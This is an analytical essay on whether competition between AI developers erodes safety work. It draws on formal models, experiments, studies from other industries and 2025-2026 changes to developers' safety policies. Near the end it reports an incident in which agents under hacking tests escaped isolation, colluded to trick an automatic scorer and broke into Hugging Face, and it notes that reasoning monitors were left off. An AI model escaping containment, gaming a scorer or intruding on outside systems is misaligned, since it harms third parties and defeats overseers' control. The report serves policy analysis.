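A developer can put more into safety and still lose part of the benefit by going faster. In Gan's model, when every lab's safety share rises from 5% to 25%, racing labs respond by moving all their remaining computing power into research. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 53.6%, compared with 4.1% for labs with the same safety budget under a common rule.

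### When danger makes rivals slow down

A shared danger can also lead rivals to hold back. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that can change how fast they develop capability at any moment. Safety research advances at a fixed rate, slower than the firms' top speed. Whenever the leading firm's capability is ahead of safety, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. "Pacing" means keeping capability level with safety.

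The outcome depends on how dangerous racing is:

- **Low danger:** the firms race, and no lasting restraint is possible from a level start.
- **Medium danger:** both racing and pacing can persist, depending on what each firm expects of the other.
- **High danger:** pacing can persist, but a race in which both firms always go at full speed cannot.

The boundaries depend on how much each firm gains from its own progress and loses from its rival's. In one example, safety advances at half the firms' top speed, and a firm's own progress raises its profit twice as fast as its rival's progress lowers it. This puts the boundaries at danger levels of 0.5 and 1.0 on the model's scale. If safety research sped up to three-quarters of top speed, the boundaries would fall to 0.25 and 0.5, so the firms could cooperate at lower levels of danger.

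In the middle range, each firm prefers that both slow down, but a firm that slowed down alone would only lose its lead. Hidden work makes this worse. If firms see each other's models only after a six-month delay, a cheating firm in this example could gain a lead equal to three months of full-speed work before its rival noticed. Fudenberg and Koh therefore favour letting outside evaluators report on companies' unreleased models.

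This contradicts the warning in *Racing to the Precipice* that knowing more about rivals can make a race more dangerous. Teams in Armstrong's model choose their safety level once, so learning that a rival is close can only tempt them to cut it. Firms that choose repeatedly can also see a rival slow down and reward it by slowing down too. Frontier developers release models every few months and watch each other closely, so a model with repeated choices fits them better.

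Even then, transparency does not always help. Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin* models firms that cannot restart once they stop and that suspect their rival might never stop. If the firms have little trust in each other, they race until disaster. If they have moderate trust, faster news of a rival's decision can at first make matters worse, because each firm would rather wait for the other to stop first. Stopping early becomes stable again only when news travels very fast.

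Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, are less hopeful that danger will restrain firms. In their model, firms divide limited resources between speed and safety, so extra speed directly reduces safety work, as in the second premise. When the same total resources are spread over more firms, a larger share goes into speed and the risk of catastrophe rises. With enough firms, they all keep racing even though each expects that reaching AGI would do it more harm than good.

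In the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, Dziuda explains why a firm would join a race that could end in catastrophe. The catastrophe would hit the firm whether or not it had taken part, so it "may as well participate" and hope to win. Tan starts from the same puzzle about states in *The Suicide Region*. Investors facing great uncertainty normally wait, but the United States and China are speeding up their investment in AI while acknowledging that it could lead to catastrophe.

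Part of the disagreement comes from the number of competitors. If there are only two firms, a leader that pauses reduces the danger immediately and can expect its rival to notice, but one firm's restraint changes little when there are many. The second case seems closer to reality, since there are three leading American labs and several Chinese ones not far behind.

Gan also finds that more labs mean more danger, for a partly different reason. In that model, each new lab brings its own computing power, and every lab has one more rival to take the prize from. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues add that when there are few firms, giving each more resources can make the outcome safer, because each firm can then pursue both speed and safety. Restricting access to chips would therefore not always reduce the risk.

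### When a race need not reduce safety

The argument fails or at least weakens if one of its premises is false. The first premise requires a large prize. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race* (2026) considers a case in which racing carries a 15% chance of catastrophe and the loser of a safe race gets somewhat less than the winner. If the winner's advantage is worth less than 15% of the total, a country would do better to lose safely than to race, even if racing guaranteed victory.

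**Customers punish failures.** *To regulate or not* (2019) models competing teams that share a market in proportion to their speed, except that a team caught cutting safety may sell nothing. Suppose precautions cost each of two teams a tenth of the market's value, and a team that skips them works 1.5 times as fast. If both teams are careful, each earns 40% of the market's value. If only one skips precautions, it earns 60%, or nothing if customers find out. Skipping them is therefore more profitable only if the chance of discovery is below one in three. A big prize at the end of the race would raise that threshold.

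Customers can do this only if they notice the failure and care about it. A bank will notice if an AI agent deletes its records, but it may never learn that the developer skipped a test for whether the model would help someone attack a hospital.

**Liability would make developers bear the harm they cause.** Gan calculated that if labs kept competing for the prize but each took into account all the danger its own research added, as perfect liability would require, research would fall from 50% to 3.1% of computing power and the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 33%. In practice, no court could collect damages after a catastrophe that destroyed the industry, so a liability rule would need insurance or penalties beforehand. Liability is better suited to cyberattacks, because they leave courts, victims and companies in place.

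**Safety work can improve the product.** Companies want agents that follow instructions and stay within their permissions, so a developer that works on this may gain customers and lose little time. But safeguards against misuse also turn away some legitimate security customers. Competition may therefore encourage developers to make models reliable while loosening their restrictions on hacking.

In *Racing to the Precipice*, a leader that is far enough ahead can take full safety precautions and still win. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, which models competition between states, finds that a weak or only moderately hostile follower does not use a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader. In the experiment reported in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), people who were behind took more risks.

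This condition supports Aschenbrenner's argument for a "healthy lead", but a developer with a lead may still not be cautious. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, a leader keeps racing if safety research is too far behind, because the leader would lose too much by waiting for it. The leading American labs are also too evenly matched for any of them to relax.

### From catastrophe to cyber harm

In most of these models, a single disaster ends the competition. Cyberattacks, by contrast, happen every day, victims usually notice them eventually, and engineers can repair some of the damage. These differences weaken some of the reasons for caution and strengthen others.

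Fear for its own survival restrains a developer less when the risk is a cyberattack than when it is a catastrophe. The firms in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* slow down because a disaster would end their profits. A developer whose model helps criminals shut down a hospital would probably stay in business. It might face a lawsuit and bad publicity, but the hospital and its patients would bear most of the harm. The third premise is therefore even more plausible for cyber harm than for catastrophe.

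The number of careless developers also matters more for cyberattacks than in *Racing to the Precipice*, where only the winner's safety level counts, because an attacker can choose any available model, including one that is not the leader. Emery-Xu and colleagues found that a race becomes more dangerous the more the loser's precautions matter relative to the winner's. Each competitor then relies partly on the others' precautions and takes fewer of its own.

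Delaying a release also protects people only until a comparable model is available elsewhere. Anthropic's decision to withhold Mythos Preview would have given defenders only about two extra weeks if the safeguards on OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had been useless. Those safeguards blocked at least some attackers, so defenders had more time, but only until open-weight models caught up.

On the other hand, frequent harm makes shortcuts easier to detect and punish. Developers can study real attacks, and customers and regulators can react before the next release, as Washington did in June over one weakness in Fable 5. Developers can't learn from a catastrophe in this way. But even frequent harm is hard to trace to its source, because an attacker's code rarely shows which model wrote it. A developer that expects to escape blame has little reason to change.

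Because repair is possible, the value of a delay also depends largely on whether people use it to patch their software. But some damage cannot be repaired. Nobody can make stolen medical records secret again, and an attack on a water system could kill people. The catastrophe models remain relevant for harm of that kind.

Publishing research could reduce the risk of losing control over AI but increase the risk of hacking. Gan, writing about loss of control, finds that if every lab published its capability findings immediately, all of them would slow to the pace of the common rule, because none could get ahead. But the same openness could show criminals and hostile intelligence services how to build more dangerous models, so a policy that slows the race might lead to more attacks.

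Safety warnings can also help defenders while intensifying competition. Ding (2026), in *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*, starts from Anthropic's announcement of Mythos Preview and models a lab that finds proof of a danger. If the lab tells the public, defenders can protect themselves, but its rival may conclude that the lab is ahead and speed up. In the model, labs with a valuable lead keep quiet more often because they have the most to lose if a rival speeds up.

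Ding accepts that no one can tell from public records whether Anthropic's warning changed OpenAI's schedule. There is better evidence of a reaction in mathematics. OpenAI reported that, within days of hearing rumours of a breakthrough elsewhere, it began a targeted effort on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow.

In this model, a warning still reduces the overall risk if the lab's only reward is a lower chance of an accident that would hurt it too. The lab would warn only if that protection outweighed the harm from a faster rival. This reasoning does not hold if warnings bring other rewards. Over part of the model's range, doubling a lab's total benefit from warning doubles both the number of warnings and the chance that each one makes the rival speed up, so the rival becomes four times as likely to speed up.

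Anthropic also gained publicity and new partners from Project Glasswing, so its willingness to warn the public does not prove that the benefit outweighed the effect on its rivals.

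## What experiments and other industries show

Formal models predict what rivals would do under assumed payoffs, but real people may behave differently. In July 2026 Fernández Domingos and Han reported an experiment in which pairs of strangers played a simplified AI race for money. The results supported neither of the two main predictions they had registered before collecting data, which were that players would take fewer risks when the maximum risk was higher and that players' general willingness to gamble would affect how often they took risks in the race.

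### An AI race between strangers

Each player ran an imaginary company competing for "technological supremacy". In every round, both players chose between Safe development, which moved the company forward 1 step, and Unsafe development, which moved it 1.5 steps. Unsafe development also earned more points that round, whatever the rival did. After the fifth round and each later one, the race had a 20% chance of ending, so races should last nine rounds on average. The player who was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and players who tied split the prize.

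Only winners could suffer a setback, which wiped out everything they had earned in the race. The chance was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a cap of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. With the 90% cap, a winner who had chosen Unsafe in half the rounds had a 45% chance of losing everything.

Players chose Unsafe about 56% of the time under both the 60% cap and the 90% cap. Their choices in an earlier gambling task, where the options ranged from a guaranteed 28 points to a coin toss for 2 or 70, did not predict how they raced.

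After seeing these results, Fernández Domingos and Han added the group with the 10% cap, which chose Unsafe 64% of the time. In a simple comparison, that is significantly more often than the other two groups did. But this group played months later, and 69% of its members were South African, compared with 23% in the 60% group. The difference is not significant in an analysis that adjusts for the players' backgrounds and treats the two members of a pair as linked.

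The rules help explain why a higher cap made so little difference. Suppose both players choose Safe throughout a nine-round race. They tie, and each gets 50 points from the prize. If one of them switches to Unsafe for a single round, that player wins by half a step. The chance of a setback is 10% under the 90% cap, so the expected prize rises from 50 points to 90. Under the 60% cap it rises to 93. Both groups therefore had almost the same reason to take a little risk. These figures do not explain why players took so much risk. Under the 90% cap, a winner who chose Unsafe as often as the average player would have had about an even chance of losing everything.

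### Copying a reckless rival

The findings behind the paper's title, *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development*, come from analyses that Fernández Domingos and Han had not planned in advance. They looked at 2,888 decisions that 338 people made from the second round onwards, and at what had happened in the round before each one.

The best predictor of whether a player chose Unsafe was the rival's last move. In the most detailed analysis, among players who had just chosen Safe and were about level in the race, the odds of choosing Unsafe were 83% higher if the rival had just done so (log odds ratio 0.607, odds ratio 1.83, p = 0.002). For a player who would otherwise have chosen Unsafe half the time, that raises the probability to about 65%.

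Fernández Domingos and Han's preregistered statistical model gives a weaker result. It allows each pair its own general level of Unsafe play, and the coefficient falls to 0.282, or 33% higher odds (p = 0.057). Part of the larger figure may therefore come from pairs in which both players were reckless throughout. However, the experiment matched players at random, so a pair may have become similarly reckless by copying each other early on. Overall, there is moderate evidence that people copied a rival's risk-taking.

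The evidence about falling behind is much less reliable. Each step a player was ahead lowered the odds of an Unsafe choice by about 26% (p = 0.048), but only when the player and the rival had both just chosen Safe. This result is no longer significant if the analysis doesn't adjust for the player's first-round choice (p = 0.113). Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, those who were ahead were slightly more likely to do so again. In simpler versions of the analysis, players who were ahead also took slightly more risks.

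These results cannot show that competition itself makes people take risks, because every player had a rival. Fernández Domingos and Han varied only the cap on the risk. To test the effect of competition, they would have needed a comparison group of people who developed the same technology alone. Some of those people might also have chosen Unsafe more than half the time, since it paid more in every round.

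The players' situation was also very unlike an AI company's. They came from an online recruitment site and spent about 20 minutes on the study. Each could see all of the rival's past moves, whereas labs keep much of their safety work private. A company also has customers, regulators, and employees who may object to a shortcut. Most importantly, the players risked only their own winnings, while in the usual argument about AI races, most of the harm falls on other people. If a setback had hurt a stranger instead, players might have been more careful, or they might have been less careful because they would have lost nothing themselves.

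### The same task with and without a rival

An earlier laboratory experiment did include people without rivals. In *Competition for novelty reduces information sampling in a research game*, Tiokhin and Derex (2019) asked whether scientists work less carefully when they fear that someone else will publish first. They recruited 260 students at Arizona State University, and a journal approved their study plan before they collected the data.

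Each student had to guess which of two colours was more common beneath a grid of 25 black tiles. Students could uncover as many tiles as they liked before guessing, but uncovering each one took time. Those without a rival gained a point for a correct guess and lost one for a wrong one. The others played against the recorded performance of an earlier student, and got nothing for a grid if that student had already guessed it correctly.

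Students with a rival uncovered fewer tiles and guessed wrong more often. Tiokhin and Derex had decided in advance to count the result as confirmed only if competition reduced the number of tiles by more than 1.2. A small pilot study had found a reduction of about four tiles. In another version of the game, students had to solve an arithmetic problem to uncover each tile, so they could also beat a rival by working harder. The results did not show whether competition made them work harder.

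This is better evidence that rivalry causes carelessness than the AI race game provides, but it has limits. The experimenters put students in the competitive version whenever a recorded rival was available, rather than at random. The task is also very different from testing an AI model, and a wrong guess cost a student only 15 cents.

The scoring rules also gave some students a reason to be careful. The best plan against a rival who uncovers many tiles is to guess slightly sooner, but against one who guesses after only a few, it is better to take more time, because the hasty rival will often be wrong and leave the point for someone else. The pressure to rush therefore depends on whether careless work can still win.

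### Rushed protein structures

The best field evidence that competition lowers quality comes from structural biology. Structural biologists work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins, which helps others design drugs, and deposit the results in a public database, the Protein Data Bank. The database includes objective quality scores for each structure, such as how fine a detail the experiment could detect. *Race to the Bottom* (Hill and Stein, 2025) used these scores to study about 20,000 structures.

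They first estimated how important each protein would have looked before anyone began work on it, by predicting how often other scientists would cite the result. They then compared structures at the 90th percentile of this ranking with structures at the 10th. The higher-ranked structures were about 60% more likely to be in a race between teams. Scientists finished these structures about two and a half months sooner, and the structures were 0.7 standard deviations lower in quality.

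Hill and Stein tested in several ways whether the quality gap arises because important proteins are harder to work on. Adjusting for protein size reduced the gap by only about a tenth. Senior scientists also did worse work on their important projects than on their other ones, so the gap does not come from careless people choosing popular topics.

Hill and Stein's most useful comparison is with structural genomics groups, which governments fund to map proteins widely. These groups publish papers on only about a fifth of their structures, so they have much less reason to worry about being first. The quality of their structures fell less with a protein's importance than that of other groups' structures did. If important proteins were merely harder to map, quality should have fallen equally for both. Hill and Stein attribute the remaining gap, 0.4 standard deviations, to competition. With a gap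 of that size, a randomly chosen structure from the less competitive end would be better than one from the more competitive end about 61% of the time.

Hill and Stein's results for structures that really had been in a race fit less well. Teams finished these structures about five months sooner, but the quality was no worse. Hill and Stein argue that scientists react to the rivals they fear, and often do not know whether a rival exists. That is plausible in a secretive field, but the conclusion then depends on the comparison with the structural genomics groups.

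A survey experiment supports the explanation. Hill and Stein asked 309 structural biologists to imagine a project with promising early results. They told some, chosen at random, that another team was very probably working on the same thing, and told the rest that this was unlikely. Those with a probable rival said they would finish in 11 months, while the others said 17. They also planned slightly fewer checks, scoring 3.4% lower on an index of steps such as repeating key experiments. A survey of more than 8,000 researchers in structural biology and other fields gave mostly similar results.

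The scientists expected to save a third of the time while dropping very few checks. Some of the six months may have been slack that competition would usefully remove. But the survey asked only whether they would do each check, not how thoroughly, and few people like to admit they would skip one. About one in ten of the structural biologists who received the survey completed it.

Other scientists later closed about three-quarters of the quality gap by solving the same structures again, but they usually had to repeat the whole experiment, at roughly $120,000 each time. Hill and Stein estimate that scientists have spent between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion since 1971 on improving rushed structures.

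They also mention AstraZeneca's trial of its Covid-19 vaccine, in which some volunteers received half a dose by mistake, probably because of the extreme time pressure. The company could have corrected the study only by recruiting new volunteers and starting again. But a pandemic creates urgency even without competitors, so this single case is weak evidence about the effects of rivalry.

### Faster security patches

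Studies of cyber security at software companies suggest the opposite. Products from several companies often contain the same vulnerability, for example because they share code. Arora, Forman and colleagues (2005), in *Competitive and Strategic Effects in the Timing of Patch Release*, examined how the number and type of companies affected by a vulnerability changed the time each took to release a patch.

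Arora and colleagues found that two kinds of pressure led companies to release patches sooner. Companies that sold similar products released patches 52 days earlier on average, which the researchers attribute to customers comparing them and punishing the slow ones. Companies also released patches about 24 days earlier because another affected company, even one in a different market, might publish its patch first and reveal the flaw to attackers. A later version of the research, *Competition and patching of security vulnerabilities* (Arora, Forman and colleagues, 2010), also found both effects.

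The second effect is probably stronger today, since an AI model can turn a published fix into a working exploit for about $1,000. The 52-day figure is less certain because nobody assigned flaws to companies at random. A flaw that affects many competing products may also get more publicity or be more serious, and either could speed up a patch. The studies measure how soon a patch came out, so a hasty patch that broke something else would count as a success.

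More competitors do not always lead to faster patching. *The Impact of Competition Intensity on Software Security* (Jo, 2024) studied web browsers, which are free to users and earn money from advertising, and found that browser makers released patches faster when a few large companies held most of the market. The benefit was smaller if one company was too dominant. This is compatible with Arora and colleagues' earlier finding that companies with larger sales patched faster. A company with more users has more to lose when attackers exploit a flaw, but its incentive to patch also depends on whether those users could switch to a rival.

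### When rivalry helps and when it hurts

The results conflict less than they seem to, because speed affects patches and experiments differently. Companies that compete to release patches sooner also improve safety, because they fix vulnerabilities sooner, while scientists who finish an experiment sooner have usually left something out.

*Sell First, Fix Later* (Arora, Caulkins and Telang, 2003) models a software company that decides when to release a product and how much to spend on fixing it afterwards. When two companies compete, the one with the more valuable product releases it earlier and with more bugs than a monopolist would, then spends more on patches. The finding that competitors patch quickly is therefore not evidence that they test thoroughly before release. Customers may still be better off, because a monopolist would release the product too late, but only if patches can stop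 the damage from early bugs in time.

The cases also differ in how people reward good work and who pays for bad work:

| Case | Reward for being first | Who can see poor work | Who pays for it | Effect of rivalry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI race game | The whole £2 prize, for any lead | Both players | The winner | Unknown, because everyone had a rival |
| Tile game | The point, if the guess is right | Only the guesser | The guesser | Less evidence, more mistakes |
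| Protein structures | More attention from other scientists | Anyone who checks the scores | Whoever uses or repeats the work | Lower quality, by about 0.4 standard deviations |
| Security patches | Customers who might otherwise leave | Customers, if a patch is late | Customers, and the seller if they leave | Patches about 52 days sooner |

The protein studies show the limits of transparency, which people often suggest as a remedy for shortcuts. Scientists rushed even though the database scores every structure, because colleagues still gave most of the credit to whoever came first. Making quality visible protects users only if the people giving the rewards act on it, as software customers apparently did when they compared how fast companies released patches.

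Making people bear the losses from their own carelessness does not always prevent it. Players in the AI race game bore the full loss from a setback and still chose Unsafe more than half the time. The prize was large compared with what they could earn in a round, and a lead of half a step was enough to win it. A penalty works better when a small lead earns only a small reward.

But even a modest reward can make people hurry. *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (Hill and Stein, 2023) found that teams that lost a race were only 2.6% less likely to publish at all, though winners got more attention. Yet the biologists in the survey said they would finish six months earlier if they had a probable rival. AI developers might likewise rush to gain a few weeks' lead, even if they do not expect it to last.

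Hill and Stein suggest that two further conditions must hold for rivalry to lower quality in other fields. Competitors must be able to tell in advance which projects are valuable, and quality must come from steady work rather than a lucky breakthrough. AI developers meet the first condition, since they all know a more capable model will sell. Much safety testing meets the second, because testers with more time can try more attacks. Inventing a new safeguard may depend more on luck, so an extra month might not produce one.

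These cases suggest that competition between developers of AI models with hacking skills will affect different kinds of safety work differently. Testing whether criminals could misuse a model resembles careful work on a protein. Customers rarely see whether the developer did it properly, and the victims of an attack usually suffer the harm if it did not. Fixing a published weakness in a model's safeguards is more like patching, because outsiders can see how long the developer takes. Even then, customers will push hard for a fix only if the weakness threatens them.

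## What frontier developers did under competitive pressure

Five episodes from 2025 and 2026 come closest to showing that competition made developers cut safety work. An episode counts as a safety shortcut only if a developer cut back on safety measures it had earlier promised or judged necessary, and did so for speed or competitive position. Only Anthropic's change to its safety policy in February 2026 clearly qualifies, and the evidence of motive comes from Anthropic itself.

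| Date | What happened | Prior promise or judgement | Reduction | Motive of speed or position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March to August 2025 | Google and xAI published safety documents late | Yes | Yes, a delay | Unknown |
| April 2025 | OpenAI reportedly gave some testers days instead of months | No promised length | Yes | Insiders say so; OpenAI credits automation |
| April 2025 | OpenAI reserved the right to relax its safeguards if a rival lacked them | Yes | Only on paper | Yes, if OpenAI uses the right |
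| February 2026 | Anthropic gave up its promise to pause whatever its rivals did | Yes | Yes | Yes, by its own account |
| July 2026 | OpenAI restarted tests before it understood a security incident | None published | Unclear | Unknown |

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic published its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger. Anthropic replaced this promise on 24 February 2026. The new version, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), explains that the old commitment applied "without regard to whether other frontier AI developers would do the same". It lists the precautions Anthropic plans to take whatever its rivals do and, separately, stricter precautions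 it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic writes of the stricter precautions that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

Anthropic still promises to delay a "highly capable" model, roughly one that could double the pace of AI progress, in two situations. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable model, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that the risk of catastrophe is contained, or until it no longer believes it has "a significant lead". If it has strong evidence that every competitor with a comparable model can make such an argument, it will wait until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

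The formal models predict the most danger when a race is close and a rival is careless, and neither promise applies in that case. The race between the leading labs is certainly close.

Some press coverage misread the revised policy. Tech Newsday's *Anthropic drops binding AI safety pledge in revised policy* reports that Anthropic "will not necessarily delay" its own models if rivals go ahead with weaker protections. The quoted words come from a passage about a rival that has adopted a better safeguard, which Anthropic could copy at similar cost. The policy contains no promise for the case where a close rival has weaker protections.

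The company's reason is the fourth premise of the race argument, that no developer can bind the others. Anthropic writes that if one developer paused while the rest carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. By Anthropic's own account, this situation looked likely but had "not yet arisen", so the company gave up the promise before any rival had forced it to choose.

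A footnote to the old promise, in version 2, already allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a rival had passed the same danger threshold without equivalent ones, on the grounds that Anthropic would then add little to the risk. Commenters on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a discussion on the LessWrong forum, disagree about whether policies of this kind ever meant that a company would pause alone. The change still weakens the promise, because it turns a rare exception into the normal rule.

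Pressure from the Pentagon is another possible explanation besides competition, but a direct link is doubtful. The new version took effect on the day Hegseth gave Amodei the Pentagon's ultimatum, and Tech Newsday mentions the two together. However, the Pentagon wanted Anthropic to drop limits on military use, which are in its contracts and not in this policy. Anthropic's board also has to approve every revision, so Anthropic is unlikely to have rewritten the whole policy in response to one meeting.

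A better explanation is that the old promises were about to become hard to keep. On 10 February Anthropic (2026) reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automating AI research, but that ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and took more subjective judgement than the company liked. Crossing the threshold would have triggered further requirements under a system that Anthropic replaced two weeks after the report. Anthropic might have wanted to replace it even without rivals, though pausing puts a company at a much greater disadvantage when others keep going.

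Anthropic also took on new duties to publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months, submit some of these reports to outside review, and grade itself against public safety goals that it calls "not hard commitments". In April it clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it saw fit. The appendix on competitors remained in version 3.4 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* in July.

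So far there is no sign that the change led Anthropic to release a model it would otherwise have held back. Six weeks after the revision, it kept Mythos Preview off general sale because of the model's hacking ability, although the policy did not obviously require this. Version 3.0 sets thresholds for two levels of chemical or biological weapons, sabotage by AI systems, and automated research, but not for hacking.

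Two earlier changes at Anthropic show how hard it can be to tell a shortcut from an improvement. In 2024 the company admitted that it had finished a round of tests three days after its three-month deadline. It then extended the deadline to six months because, it said, the shorter interval had led to rushed, lower-quality tests. In May 2025 it changed one of its security standards to no longer require protection against sophisticated insiders, such as a skilled employee who wants to steal a model. Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4, the first model to which it applied that standard. Anthropic argued that the danger came mainly from large numbers of users getting past the safeguards, and much less from theft by an employee. That argument is reasonable, but because the change came so soon before the launch, it is unclear whether the launch depended on it.

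### OpenAI's clause about rivals

Ten months before Anthropic's revision, OpenAI changed its safety framework to account for competitors. It announced in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) that it "may adjust our requirements" if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the danger had actually changed, then acknowledge the adjustment publicly, judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards "at a level more protective", presumably than the rival's.

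The third condition is weaker than it sounds. Once a careless rival has released a dangerous model, attackers can use that model, so OpenAI could nearly always argue that relaxing its own safeguards adds little risk. The second condition is the most useful because outsiders can check it.

Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause, but OpenAI seems not to have used it, even though open-weight rivals such as GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3.1 Pro have arguably triggered it. The changes OpenAI published in August 2026 made its requirements stricter.

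The 2025 update made a more immediate reduction by removing persuasion, such as AI-written political propaganda, from the dangers OpenAI's framework covers. Fortune described this as turning a mandatory test into a voluntary one. OpenAI said it would handle persuasion through other rules, such as its limits on political campaigning, and that the framework was for harms that are severe and either immediate or impossible to undo. It did not mention competitors, but dropping a test saves time whatever the reason, so OpenAI's explanation does not show whether competition was a motive.

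A 2025 post, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, argued that the framework committed OpenAI to little and that the company had not yet decided how to handle a model at the Critical level. The second point proved right. In August 2026, when its model Astra seemed to be approaching that level, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). The changes it described add monitoring and security, even though a developer that rewrites a rule just as a model reaches it could easily be making room for the model. OpenAI says it will also keep using its separate *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers its legal duties, including those under the European Union's AI Act.

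### Shorter tests and late documents in 2025

A few days before OpenAI's update, the Financial Times reported that some testers were getting less than a week with a new OpenAI model, compared with six months for GPT-4 in 2023. Anonymous sources familiar with the testing blamed pressure to keep up with rivals. This is the most direct testimony that competition shortened tests. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* also mentions the reports.

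OpenAI gave an explanation that does not involve rivals. It said it can now improve a model without a major new training run, so it releases models more often, and it has built automated tests to keep up while experts still do slower "deep dives". A model that differs little from its predecessor needs less new testing, but a person who had tested GPT-4 told the newspaper that some dangerous abilities emerged only after two months. Automated tests also mostly find what their designers thought to look for. OpenAI had not promised a fixed length of testing, so the episode fails the first test unless the company had privately judged that longer testing was necessary.

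In 2025, developers also published some safety documents late and others not at all. Google released an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro in March and its safety report about three weeks later, although it had promised governments that it would publish such information. xAI missed its own May deadline for a finished safety framework by about three months, and launched Grok 4 in July without a safety report. OpenAI published no safety report for GPT-4.1, explaining that it was not a frontier model. The day after launching GPT-4.1, OpenAI promised to keep publishing its findings "with each frontier model release", which leaves the company to decide which models count as frontier models.

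Because the documents were late, outsiders could not check the developers' testing while people were first using the models. The delays do not prove that either developer skipped tests, and Google said it had already tested its model. Competition may have caused the delays, but so could a small safety team or a developer placing little value on documentation. xAI was also a much younger company than Google at the time.

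Since January 2026, California's SB 53, a narrower successor to the vetoed SB 1047, has required large frontier developers to publish a safety framework, and a report whenever they release a new frontier model. The law covers every large developer that operates in the state, so none gains an advantage by delaying its report. It does not set a minimum testing period.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

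In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skill escaped their isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face without being told to. The testing organisation METR investigated with Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reports that about 1,200 agents had been helping one another to cheat on the test, and that about 700 joined the attack, most often to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it.

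OpenAI says in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that it missed two chances to prevent this. In late May one of its teams saw agents communicating with each other and reaching the internet when they should not have been able to. The people who led the response to a related security incident on 5 July did not realise what that meant. They fixed the damage they knew about. By 8 July OpenAI had restarted its hacking tests, and the agents got out again almost immediately.

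The second chance was monitoring. OpenAI had software that checks models' written reasoning for signs of misconduct, but did not run it on these tests. It later found that its current system would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI did not notice suspicious activity until 19 July, three days after Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion.

OpenAI said it had reserved this monitoring for the work it considered most dangerous. The accident happened during safety work. OpenAI had deliberately run the tests with fewer safeguards than its public products have, to measure what the models could do and then decide what protection they needed. Hugging Face's Delangue criticized the gap in monitoring, telling Fortune in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) that watching agents' logs is "101 of agent monitoring".

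No public evidence links the failure to haste. Restarting within three days looks hurried, and leaving out the monitoring saved computing power. But each mistake could also have happened at a company with no rivals. The May warning did not reach the right people, and OpenAI trusted its isolation to work. The test was also very hard, with 198 of its 898 tasks never solved by any OpenAI model, and the agents rarely gave up. Leaving these tests unmonitored did not break any promise OpenAI had published. The restart would count as a shortcut if managers turned out to have overruled a recommendation for a longer stop to protect a release date.

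METR's investigation could not settle this. Its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) says that three people spent a total of six days at OpenAI and concentrated on 7 to 13 July. Their agreement with the company covered the agents' behaviour but not the effectiveness of its safeguards. Commenters on the LessWrong copy of the report complained that the investigators could not query the main model involved and had relied heavily on OpenAI's own GPT-5.6 to read the transcripts, although a model of that family had taken part in the attack. METR took no payment from OpenAI and says that, apart from exceptions it notes, OpenAI's redactions left out nothing important to its conclusions.

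A broader investigation of the same kind might not have revealed much about the role of competition either. Soon after the break-in, METR called for independent "root cause" studies of the worst incidents, The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports. Such studies would examine the agents' motives and how training had produced them, but whether competition played a part depends on the managers' motives.

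California's lawsuit may get closer to an answer, since the state can ask the court for OpenAI's internal documents. Attorney General Rob Bonta sued on 16 November. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that Bonta accuses the company of knowingly developing advanced models without the necessary safeguards and of misleading the public about it. He wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from them. *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) quotes the state as calling the attack "entirely foreseeable". A company with no competitors could have done everything alleged here, and Boone's account of the complaint doesn't mention a rival or a deadline.

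OpenAI replied that every major AI lab has identified the same problem, and there is evidence to support this. The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026) reports that Bonta called the break-in one of "80 known incidents", and METR had documented dozens of cases across the major companies. If all the labs make similar mistakes, the common cause could be competition or the difficulty of containing agents that are good at hacking.

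### Delays that developers accepted

OpenAI's response to the break-in is some of the best evidence that rivals don't always force developers to hurry. The company stopped frontier models in its research systems from running code or using internet tools, then let projects resume one at a time. It also paused a major stage of training for two weeks on the models it planned to release next, and put its largest planned training run on hold. OpenAI says in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that the work brought "great cost and delays to frontier research".

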